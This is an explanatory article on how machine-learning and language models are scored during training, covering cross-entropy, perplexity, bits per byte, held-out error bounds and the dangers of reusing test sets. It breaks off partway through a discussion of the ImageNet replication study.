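# Evaluation during training: what loss and held-out error reveal about an AI model

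## How a model is scored while it learns

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that together determine its output for a given input. The input might be a photograph and the output a label, or the input might be the start of a sentence and the output a prediction of the next word. A training program sets the weights automatically. It runs the model on examples, scores the outputs with a formula, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many thousands of times. The formula, called the cost function or loss, turns the model's output and the desired output into one number, and a lower number is better.

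Developers can therefore measure their model at every step of training, long before anyone uses it. They also compute the same measure on data kept out of training, to estimate how the model will do on material it hasn't learned from. They use these figures to judge whether training is working, when to stop it and which version of the model to keep. It is harder to tell whether the figures also indicate how the model will behave once people use it, and that depends on exactly what the loss formula measures.

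### One step of training

A language model, for example, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

At the start of a training step, the program draws a batch, a small random sample of the training data. *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for applied mathematicians, explains that using all the data at every step can take a prohibitive amount of computation when there are many weights and many examples. Using one random example takes the least computation, and averaging over a small sample is a compromise between the two. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes the same compromise under its usual name, minibatch stochastic gradient descent.

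The model then computes its outputs for the batch. A language model's raw outputs are logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The program computes the loss by comparing these probabilities with the tokens that came next in the text, then averages it over the batch.

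Now the program works out, for each weight, how fast that average loss would rise if the weight grew slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. Backpropagation, the method that computes it, works backwards from the loss through the model and reuses intermediate results along the way, which keeps the cost manageable even with billions of weights. The step ends with the update:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

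Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the step is guaranteed to reduce the training loss if η is small enough.

That guarantee holds for a gradient computed over all the training data. A step computed from one batch can improve the fit to that batch and worsen the fit to other data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the same observation about the perceptron, a learning algorithm from the 1950s, where correcting one example may introduce errors on others. This is one reason the loss in a real training run falls unevenly. At intervals the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that developers can return to that version of the model.

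### Squared error and cross-entropy

When a model predicts a quantity, the usual loss is the squared error, (y − f(x))², where f(x) is the prediction for the input x and y is the true value. If the model forecasts a high of 18 degrees and the day reaches 21, the squared error is 9. A miss of six degrees gives a squared error of 36, so large misses dominate the average.

When the correct output is one of several options, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct option. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose a language model predicts four tokens of text and gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their mean is 1.15 nats. Half of the total comes from the last token. The loss on a token is zero if the model gives the correct token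 a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Researchers often report the same result as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the mean cross-entropy, here 3.16. A model that chose evenly among about three options at each position would score much the same, hence the name. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes a family of six open language models, most of which have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. An untrained model with that vocabulary starts out spreading its probability roughly evenly over all the tokens, which gives a perplexity of about 250,624 and a cross-entropy of about 12.43 nats.

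The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that option, minus 1 if that option is correct. Suppose there are two options, each with a logit of 0, so that each has a probability of 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. The derivative is −0.5 for the correct option and +0.5 for the other, so a gradient step with a step size of 1 moves the logits to 0.5 and −0.5. The probability of the correct option rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. A second step with the same step size raises the probability only to 0.82 and lowers the loss to 0.19, because the gradient shrinks as the prediction gets closer to the answer.

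In a real network, the program changes the logits by adjusting the weights. Since every output depends on many of the same weights, a step that improves the predictions for one sentence also changes those for many others. Useful learning depends on this, but it also means that training on one batch can worsen the fit on another.

Squared error would also give a gradient for a choice between options, but a poor one, because the model would learn slowest from its worst mistakes. Lecture notes hosted by Columbia University consider a classifier that puts nearly all its probability on the wrong label for a training example. If the correct label has a probability of 0.01, the derivative of half the squared error on that probability with respect to the logit has a size of about 0.0098. With cross-entropy, the size is 0.99, about a hundred times larger.

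### Why training does not use accuracy

Most people who use a classifier care about how often it is right. The zero-one loss measures this by assigning 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so its average is the error rate. It would be natural to train on this loss directly.

The slope of the zero-one loss does not indicate how to adjust a model's weights. If a model puts a probability of 0.30 on the correct one of two options, and a small change to a weight raises that to 0.31, the answer is still wrong and the loss is still 1, so the derivative is zero. The loss changes only where two options tie, and there it jumps, so it has no derivative. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* concludes that the stochastic gradient method "fails entirely" on this objective. Other methods do not solve the problem in general, because minimising the zero-one loss on a sample is NP-hard even for linear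 rules, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a practical amount of time.

Cross-entropy is therefore a surrogate, a smooth formula that stands in for the error rate. It registers the move from 0.30 to 0.31. But a stand-in needs some justification, and for a long time the theory offered little beyond an assurance about the ideal case: a model that nearly minimised cross-entropy over all possible functions would also nearly minimise the error rate. Real models come from a restricted family, such as neural networks of a given shape, and real training stops short of the minimum. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved a bound that covers those conditions. In its simplest form it reads:

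excess error rate ≤ √(2 × excess cross-entropy)

"Excess" means the amount above the best that the model's family can reach. This form of the bound applies when the family contains the best possible predictor; otherwise the bound has additional terms. The bound is loose in practice. An excess of 0.02 nats guarantees only that the error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best, and guaranteeing that it is within one percentage point would require an excess of at most 0.00005 nats.

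The bound also holds in only one direction. Low cross-entropy implies a low error rate, but a model that always gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.51 makes no errors and has a cross-entropy of 0.67, barely better than a coin toss. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, practitioners mostly use surrogate losses such as cross-entropy heuristically and find out by trial and error whether they work.

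### Training, validation and test sets

All the averages so far are averages over some sample of data. For a sample of n examples, each an input x with a desired output y, statisticians call this average the empirical risk of the model f:

Rₛ(f) = (1/n) × ( loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) )

When the sample is the training data, the empirical risk is the training loss. What developers want to be low is the expected loss, the average over the whole distribution from which the data come:

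R(f) = E( loss(f(x), y) )

The E stands for that average. No one can compute R(f), because no one has the whole distribution. When the sample is the training data, the difference R(f) − Rₛ(f) is called the generalisation gap. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* uses it to split the problem into making the training loss small and keeping the gap small. Neither is enough alone. For example, a model that outputs 0 for every input has almost no gap but is almost always useless.

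The average loss on a random sample is a fair estimate of a model's expected loss if the model was fixed in advance. Training breaks this condition because the weights are fitted to the same sample used to compute the average. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* illustrate the effect by fitting polynomial curves of increasing order to a handful of points. The error on those points falls steadily as the curves become more flexible, because a more flexible curve can always match a simpler one or fit the points more closely. The fifth-order curve does best on points left out of the fit. The ninth-order curve has a lower training error but shows clear signs of overfitting, meaning that it follows the noise in its training points.

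Developers divide their data into three sets. The training program computes the gradient at every step from the training set alone. Developers use the validation set as often as they like during development to compare learning rates, model sizes and checkpoints. A model picked this way from many candidates has often done well on the validation set partly by luck. Developers use the test set for a final measurement, after they have made all their choices. A common division is 80% for training and 10% for each of the others, though according to the University of Edinburgh notes there is no real justification for any fixed percentages.

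Rules about who may use which data, and when, are easy to break. The same notes mention a competitor on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest platform, who reached second place on a public leaderboard by repeatedly making small adjustments. When the organisers ranked the entries again on a second test set, he fell below one of the baselines they had supplied. Error bounds address how closely held-out error tracks the expected loss and how large a held-out set that takes.

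The same formula can serve on all three sets. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge first introduce a loss as a way to judge predictions on held-out data, and people can invent one to suit their task. If that loss is differentiable, developers can then train the model by minimising it on the training set. The quantity minimised in training often includes a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting, and developers should leave that penalty out when they compare training loss with held-out error.

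### The stages of a language model's training

A modern language model is trained in several stages, each starting from the checkpoint the previous one produced. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text and acquires most of its knowledge. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model answers and acts. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score is a reward for the outcome. Between pretraining and post-training, some developers add mid-training, which keeps the pretraining objective but uses more carefully selected data.

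*K2-Horizon* gives figures for each stage of its largest model, which has about 379 billion weights.

| Stage | Material | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific and multilingual text | Probability given to the next token |
| Mid-training | About 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective data, in sequences of up to 512,000 tokens | Probability given to the next token |
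| Reinforcement learning | Tasks in five domains, among them search, tool use and scientific reasoning | A verifier's score for the outcome |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 330 billion tokens, including demonstrations aimed at remaining weaknesses | Probability given to the tokens of the demonstration |

The K2 Team trained a separate copy of the model for each reinforcement-learning domain and merged the copies before fine-tuning. Other developers arrange post-training differently, but in any such sequence the meaning of "the score" changes partway through. Pretraining loss and reinforcement-learning reward are measured on different scales.

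### In what sense this is testing

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) break an evaluation into parts that include a task, a source of inputs, a criterion for a good output and a metric that turns the criterion into a number. A training step has all four. The task is to predict the next token, the batch supplies the inputs, the criterion is a high probability on the actual next token, and the metric is cross-entropy. Training also leaves an unusually complete record. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs, so outsiders can see how the scores changed and run the model as it was at many points during training.

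Unlike other tests, the training loss changes the model it measures. The loss on each batch determines the next change to the weights, so the model comes to do whatever lowers the loss. If a tenth of the wolves in a set of photographs are labelled "dog", every training step on those pictures pushes the weights towards repeating the mistake, and the training loss can fall as the model gets better at repeating it. A low training loss is therefore good evidence that the optimisation worked, but weaker evidence that the loss formula and the data expressed what the developers wanted, because the loss is calculated from both and doesn't test either. The training loss is a target from the start, and Carro and colleagues cite Goodhart's law in this connection, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

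Separate tests also shape a model, but less directly than the training loss does. The K2 team evaluated its models throughout development and used the results to choose data and plan later stages. Its last round of fine-tuning targeted gaps that tests of the merged model had exposed. People decided how to act on these results and could ask whether a bad score reflected a bad model or a bad test, whereas a gradient step updates the model without that check.

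Developers also run separate tests much less often than they measure the loss, which is a by-product of training and takes almost no extra computation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developers cannot run evaluations for dangerous capabilities constantly, and have to leave a safety margin for what a model might learn between one round and the next.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers make a serious effort to draw out an ability, for instance with carefully written prompts or tools. When testers cannot safely or practically observe the ability in full, such as helping with a biological weapon, they measure performance on related tasks and infer the rest.

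A safety evaluation tests whether a model, with or without its safeguards, behaves acceptably in situations that could lead to harm. It has to cover what the system tends to do as well as what it can do, because the likelihood of harm depends on the system's propensity to use a dangerous capability, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes.

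## What the average loss of a language model measures

Even a perfect language model would have a loss above zero, because text is not fully predictable. Many names could follow the words "My sister is called", and no amount of training would let a model reliably predict which one a stranger will write. Part of the average loss therefore comes from the unpredictability of the text, and the rest comes from the model's errors.

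### Entropy and divergence

Take one context, meaning the text so far. Let p(w) be the probability that the token w comes next in text of this kind, and let q(w) be the probability the model gives it. The expected cross-entropy in that context splits into two terms:

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

The sums run over the whole vocabulary. The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token. It doesn't contain q, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

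The divergence is never negative. The logarithm of a positive number x is at most x − 1, and equals it only when x is 1. Applying this to q(w)/p(w) gives:

Σ p(w) log( q(w) / p(w) ) ≤ Σ p(w) ( q(w)/p(w) − 1 ) = Σ q(w) − Σ p(w) ≤ 0

The left-hand side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It is zero only if the model matches the true probability of every token. The true distribution therefore has the lowest expected loss.

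Suppose that "tea" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "coffee" follows it 30% of the time. The entropy is 0.61 nats, and a model that gives exactly these probabilities has that expected loss. A model that gives each word 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives "tea" 0.9 has a higher loss, 0.76, even though it correctly gives the more likely word the higher probability. Its overconfidence makes the loss very high in the 30% of cases where "coffee" comes next.

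The average loss over all contexts splits in the same way. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) shows that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its loss falls towards the entropy rate of the data, which is the average entropy per token given the preceding text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies this minimum as the loss of the best possible predictor. Using a larger model or more data does not change this minimum.

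Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text, which is the lowest average loss a model can achieve. Calculating it requires the true probabilities of possible continuations, but a long passage usually appears only once in a collection of text, with a single continuation. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that a loss figure alone does not show how much of it is entropy, and that finding out would require asking people. Without knowing the entropy, developers cannot estimate the divergence. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for using cross-entropy in practice, since developers can estimate it and it is never smaller than the divergence.

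Researchers can still try to estimate the floor by extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted a curve that falls towards a constant to the losses of models of many sizes, and interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data. This estimate is reliable only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the largest model in the fit.

It is hard to judge the size of an improvement without knowing the floor. A drop in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 nats removes half of the model's remaining divergence if the floor is 1.8, but only a tenth if the floor is 1.0. Comparisons between models are more reliable because, when two models predict the same tokens of the same text, the entropy cancels and the difference between their losses equals the difference between their divergences.

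### Tokenisers and bits per byte

That cancellation fails when the models use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. One tokeniser might treat "unbelievable" as a single token while another splits it into three. Longer tokens are harder to predict individually, but there are fewer of them, so the average loss per token depends partly on the tokeniser.

Developers correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokeniser. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion, in which ln 2 (about 0.693) turns nats into bits:

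bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (mean loss in nats / ln 2)

Here is the conversion for an invented passage of 1,000 bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 200 |
| Mean loss per token | 2.40 nats | 2.90 nats |
| Total loss | 600 nats | 580 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Model A has the lower loss per token, but model B gives the whole passage a higher probability. Bits per byte is also roughly the number of bits a compression program would need to store each byte of the text if it used the model's probabilities.

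Bits per byte depends on the tokeniser, although many papers call it independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this using models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, such a model's bits per byte is log₂ V multiplied by the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary raises log₂ V and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but the two changes do not cancel. On English web text, bits per byte was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two published tokenisers with vocabularies of 200,000, built by different methods, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

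The difference arises because developers build tokenisers from common strings of text, so randomly chosen tokens produce ordinary writing more often than randomly chosen bytes do. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can remove this advantage while also scoring equal predictions equally and giving the best score only to the true distribution. Bits per byte therefore measures a model and its tokeniser together. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) recommend giving the models being compared the same vocabulary where possible, and using bits per byte otherwise.

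### What the average hides

Suppose a developer measures the loss on 10,000 responses of equal length. A change to the model then raises the loss on every token of one response by 5 nats and does not change the loss on the others. The model now gives each token of that response about 1/148 of its former probability. The mean over all the responses rises by 5/10,000, or 0.0005 nats, so a mean of 2 nats would become 2.0005. If that response was the only one about a drug overdose, the developer would learn almost nothing from the mean about the damage.

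A change can also be confined to one token. Suppose a 500-token answer depends on a choice between "yes" and "no", and the probability of the correct word falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The loss on that token rises by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 nats, which adds 0.0008 to the average over the answer. A model that outputs the more likely word now gives the wrong answer. Its average loss would still fall if the loss on each of the other 499 tokens fell by 0.001 nats.

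*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a more extreme version for a common class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If a model correctly and confidently copies a very long string of zeros and ones, changing one digit of the input barely changes its predictions, so it still produces the original string and gets the changed digit wrong. That mistake adds a limited amount to the total loss, which is then divided by the length of the string to get the average. As the strings get longer and the model's confidence approaches certainty, the average loss on the wrongly copied string approaches zero. Tests on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, showed the same trend, though the measurements were noisy.

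In real text, a few common tokens account for much of the average loss. Magnusson and colleagues added up the loss of Pythia-7B, an open model, separately for each token in its vocabulary, and found that about 5% of the tokens accounted for roughly half of the total. The model predicted common tokens better than rare ones, but the common ones occurred so often that their small losses added up to more than the larger losses on rare tokens.

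The mean can also improve while the worst cases get worse. Chen and colleagues studied answers in the data to which a model gave at most 1/N of their true probability. These matter if a developer plans to draw N answers from the model and keep the best, because a good answer that is N times too rare will probably not appear. On a graph-reasoning task where they knew the true distribution, the model's divergence from that distribution fell steadily during training, but the share of answers that were too unlikely sometimes rose.

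### Loss by source of text

Developers can recover some of the detail lost in the average by calculating the loss separately for different kinds of text. If computer code makes up 2% of a held-out set and the loss on code alone rises by 0.5 nats, the overall average rises by only 0.01 nats, while the average for code shows the full increase.

Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma, a benchmark that covers 546 domains from 16 sources, including individual Reddit forums, programming languages and academic fields. They trained six models, each with a billion weights, on different collections of text and kept other conditions as similar as they could. One model, trained only on a filtered collection of web pages called C4, had a perplexity of 14 on one set of academic papers and 391,171 on another set that covered much the same literature. A uniform guess over the 250,624 tokens of the K2-Horizon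 vocabulary would have a lower perplexity of 250,624.

The second set contained a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset papers, and C4's filters may have removed such material, so the C4 model had not necessarily failed to learn science. Magnusson and colleagues therefore warn against treating low loss on a domain as a sign that a model has the skills the domain's writers value. They also found that short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexities and long threads from 4chan had lower ones, largely because a thread gives the model more context. Sources also differ in entropy, so comparing two models on one source is safer than comparing one model on two sources.

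Paloma remains in use. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports bits per byte averaged over Paloma's 16 sources, weighting them equally regardless of size. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) uses part of the benchmark and matches the held-out text to the training text. For example, it tests models trained on Wikipedia with held-out Wikipedia articles. The developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, evaluated it during training on a newer set that draws on many of the same sources. According to *Byte Language Models*, the newer set has 18,523 documents, including books, web pages, academic papers, Reddit posts, code and encyclopaedia articles.

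A breakdown by source reveals only problems that fall within a category someone has labelled. The damaged response about an overdose would stand out if medical emergencies had their own small category, but would probably disappear again in a large "web pages" category. The reversed "yes" or "no" would be just as hard to see in either category.

### When the model continues its own text

All these averages use teacher forcing. To calculate the loss on the hundredth token of a document, the program gives the model the 99 tokens that the human author wrote, even if the model would have written something else. After the prompt ends, a deployed model instead has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

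Researchers have long worried that errors would accumulate as a result, a problem they call exposure bias. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts the best-known form of the argument, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 500-token answer has about a 0.7% chance of containing no errors. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and a model that has access to its earlier output may correct a mistake or build on it.

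He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the effect on a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They had the model continue either real text or its own, and scored the continuations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human writing. If errors accumulated, the advantage of starting from real text should have grown with the length of the opening passage. But the ratio between the scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 as the passage grew from 20 to 60 tokens. When they shuffled the words of the real passage instead, the ratio rose to between 1.06 and 1.10, so the method could detect damage. They concluded that the effect was real but small, and did not grow with length.

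Their result applies to short passages of free prose, where many continuations are acceptable and a fluent but false sentence can score well. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task with one right answer at every turn. The model received a list of words with a number for each, then had to look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

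To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. A later turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even when that total was wrong, so the extra mistakes were not just earlier errors carried forward. Larger models were affected at least as much. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show the effect. Reasoning first may not help in every setting, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites separate work on conversations in which models that went wrong did not recover.

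More direct measurements are possible in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher's probabilities serve as the true distribution, so researchers can calculate the divergence exactly at any point in a text. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure that compares the student's total divergence on its own text with the total expected if every token followed text from the teacher:

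excess error = (R − n × ε) / (n × ε)

Here R is the total divergence over n tokens of the student's own text, and ε is the average divergence per token on the teacher's text. If ε is 0.02 and R is 2.6 over 100 tokens, the excess is 30%. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for a model that handles images and text, using 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the two totals widened as the responses got longer, unlike in the Wikipedia experiment. The effect of teacher forcing therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, and the held-out loss does not include it.

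### Where perplexity ranks models wrongly

A developer with two models and one held-out set will usually prefer the model with the lower perplexity. That can be the less accurate one, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as on correctness. Veličković and colleagues analyse a simplified model that chooses between two options with the same confidence c every time. If it is right in a share a of cases, its average loss is:

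−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has an average loss of 0.50 nats. One that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.98 has an average loss of 0.60 nats, because each mistake adds 3.9 nats to the total. The first model has the lower perplexity even though it is right less often.

Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to determine whether a string of up to 16 digits contained an odd number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, checkpoints with lower perplexity were generally more accurate (the correlation was −0.94, where −1 would be perfect agreement). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. They chose a task on which transformers generalize unusually poorly to longer inputs, so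 the result shows that this reversal can happen but not that it is common.

Perplexity can also be a poor guide to accuracy on multiple-choice tests, which depends only on which option the model ranks highest. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) examines compressed models. Compression can make every option less likely by a similar factor, which worsens perplexity but doesn't change the ranking. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

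Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenisers. On each of four benchmarks, they found a weak correlation between a version's bits per byte on the benchmark's text and its score. The correlations ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics. The differences between the scores were not much larger than the random variation between training runs, which would weaken any correlation, but the grammar scores were the least noisy and had the weakest correlation. In a further analysis of 49 models, they split the loss into a part for producing any of the listed options and a part for choosing the correct one. Most of the difference between tokenisers was in the first part, which has no effect on accuracy.

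Average loss has been least reliable as a guide to how well models handle long documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts tracks performance on short tasks well, but that several groups found no such relationship for long texts and tasks. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), LLaMA2 had about the same perplexity on long texts as models built for them, even though it could take in only 4,096 tokens at once. The few sentences just before a token are usually enough to predict it, so a model can score well without using anything earlier in the document.

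In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) compared 26 models of 7 to 8 billion weights that had the same training data and tokeniser and differed only in details of their design. After further training on long documents, the models' scores on HELMET, a benchmark of long-document tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Loss at the end of pretraining accounted for 29% of the variation in those scores, and loss at the end of the long-document training for only 6%. When perplexity was measured separately on 11 kinds of text, the best single predictor, perplexity on Wikipedia, accounted for only 39%. A count of how many of four design choices a model had, such as limiting some layers to a window of text, accounted for 67%.

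One proposed remedy is LongPPL, which calculates perplexity only on tokens whose prediction depends on distant text. The survey reports that LongPPL correlates well with performance on long documents, and Bertsch and colleagues found that it agreed closely with their benchmarks. It is less suitable for short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared short chains of reasoning written in different styles and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

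## Held-out error as an estimate of performance on new data

A held-out score is an average over a sample, so it can be higher or lower than the expected loss by chance. Statisticians can bound the likely size of this difference if the examples are independent draws from the distribution the developer cares about and the model is fixed before anyone scores it on them.

### How far off the score can be

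Suppose a classifier has a true error rate R and gets a share R̂ of n held-out examples wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the probability that the two differ by t or more:

P( |R̂ − R| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The size and design of the model don't appear in the formula, so the bound is the same for a simple linear rule and for a network with billions of weights. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, and solving for t gives the margin of error:

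t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 10,000 examples, the margin t is √(3.69/20,000), or 0.014. If the classifier gets 12% of the examples wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 10.6% and 13.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

A developer who picks the best of k models needs all k scores to be close to the truth. The chance that at least one score is off by t is at most k times the chance for a single score, so the margin becomes:

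t = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

For 1,000 models and the same 10,000 examples, the margin is 2.3 percentage points. It holds for whichever model scores best, provided the developer fixed all 1,000 before seeing any scores. A million models would widen it only to 3.0 points, because k, the number of models, appears inside a logarithm.

Applying the formula to a language model takes more care. Hoeffding's inequality requires scores with a limited range, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. Tokens from one document are also far from independent, so a thousand articles of a thousand tokens each provide much less evidence than a million independent draws would. The number of documents is therefore often a better guide to n than the number of tokens.

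### Why reuse breaks the guarantee

Developers usually score one model on the held-out examples, change something in response and score the next, rather than fixing the list of models in advance. By the tenth model, their choices depend on the held-out examples through the nine earlier scores. Choosing among the checkpoints of a single run is a mild case of this dependence. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly when models depend on earlier scores, even if the test set stays hidden and no model trains on it.

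The resulting error can be large. For example, a developer might have 10,000 held-out examples, each with one of two labels assigned by coin toss, so that no classifier can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The developer scores 1,000 classifiers that guess at random, then reverses the answers of every one that scored below 50%. The classifiers now average about 50.4% on these examples. A majority vote among them scores about 60%, because their small advantages add up, but it is right only half the time on new data. Because the vote was built using the 1,000 scores, its own score is off by about 10 points, compared with a margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

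In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an ordinary way of choosing attributes for a classifier. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out set, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier's accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out accuracy was too high because the analyst had used the held-out set to choose the attributes.

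Dwork and colleagues also compared how much data is needed when the analyst fixes all the questions in advance and when each question can depend on earlier answers. In the first case, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions. In the second, it can grow in proportion to the number of questions if the analyst receives exact averages.

### The reusable holdout

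Their remedy limits how much the answers reveal about any one held-out example. It borrows from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set O of possible outputs:

P( M(S) is in O ) ≤ e^ε × P( M(S′) is in O )

When ε is small, replacing one example hardly changes the probability of any output, so an analyst who sees only such outputs cannot learn enough about individual examples to fit a model to their quirks. Dwork and colleagues proved that if such a procedure chooses what to measure, the sample average differs from the true average by more than ε with probability at most 6 exp(−ε²n). With n = 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the difference is at most 2.2 percentage points, plus the error from the noise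 that privacy requires. The result resembles Hoeffding's inequality but holds even when the choice of what to measure depends on the data.

They turned this into an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can access the held-out set only through the algorithm. For each query, such as the accuracy of a new model, Thresholdout computes the average on each set. If the two averages are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering once it has returned a set number of held-out figures.

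The number of held-out examples this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, as long as few queries expose overfitting. On the random data, with the threshold set at 4 percentage points, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result and gave estimates within about 4 points of the true values. In a second simulation with 20 informative attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier. Both simulations used looser settings than the proof requires, so they support the method but do not demonstrate its formal guarantee.

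*The Ladder* (2015) adapts the idea to public competitions. Its leaderboard changes only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, so competitors get no feedback from small, lucky gains. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, this protection is weaker for benchmarks that rank models on many tasks at once, because many more submissions can set a record on some ranking.

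### New test images for old benchmarks

Most developers use no such protection, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning directly on test data as common practice. By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. If this reuse had inflated the scores, the classifiers should have scored lower on new images from the same sources.

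For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They drew the images from the original sources, matched the upload period for ImageNet, and followed the original instructions for checking labels. They tested models spanning a decade of research on these images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

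To separate the possible causes, they split the difference between a model's old and new error rates into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − R₁) + (R₁ − R₂) + (R₂ − new score)

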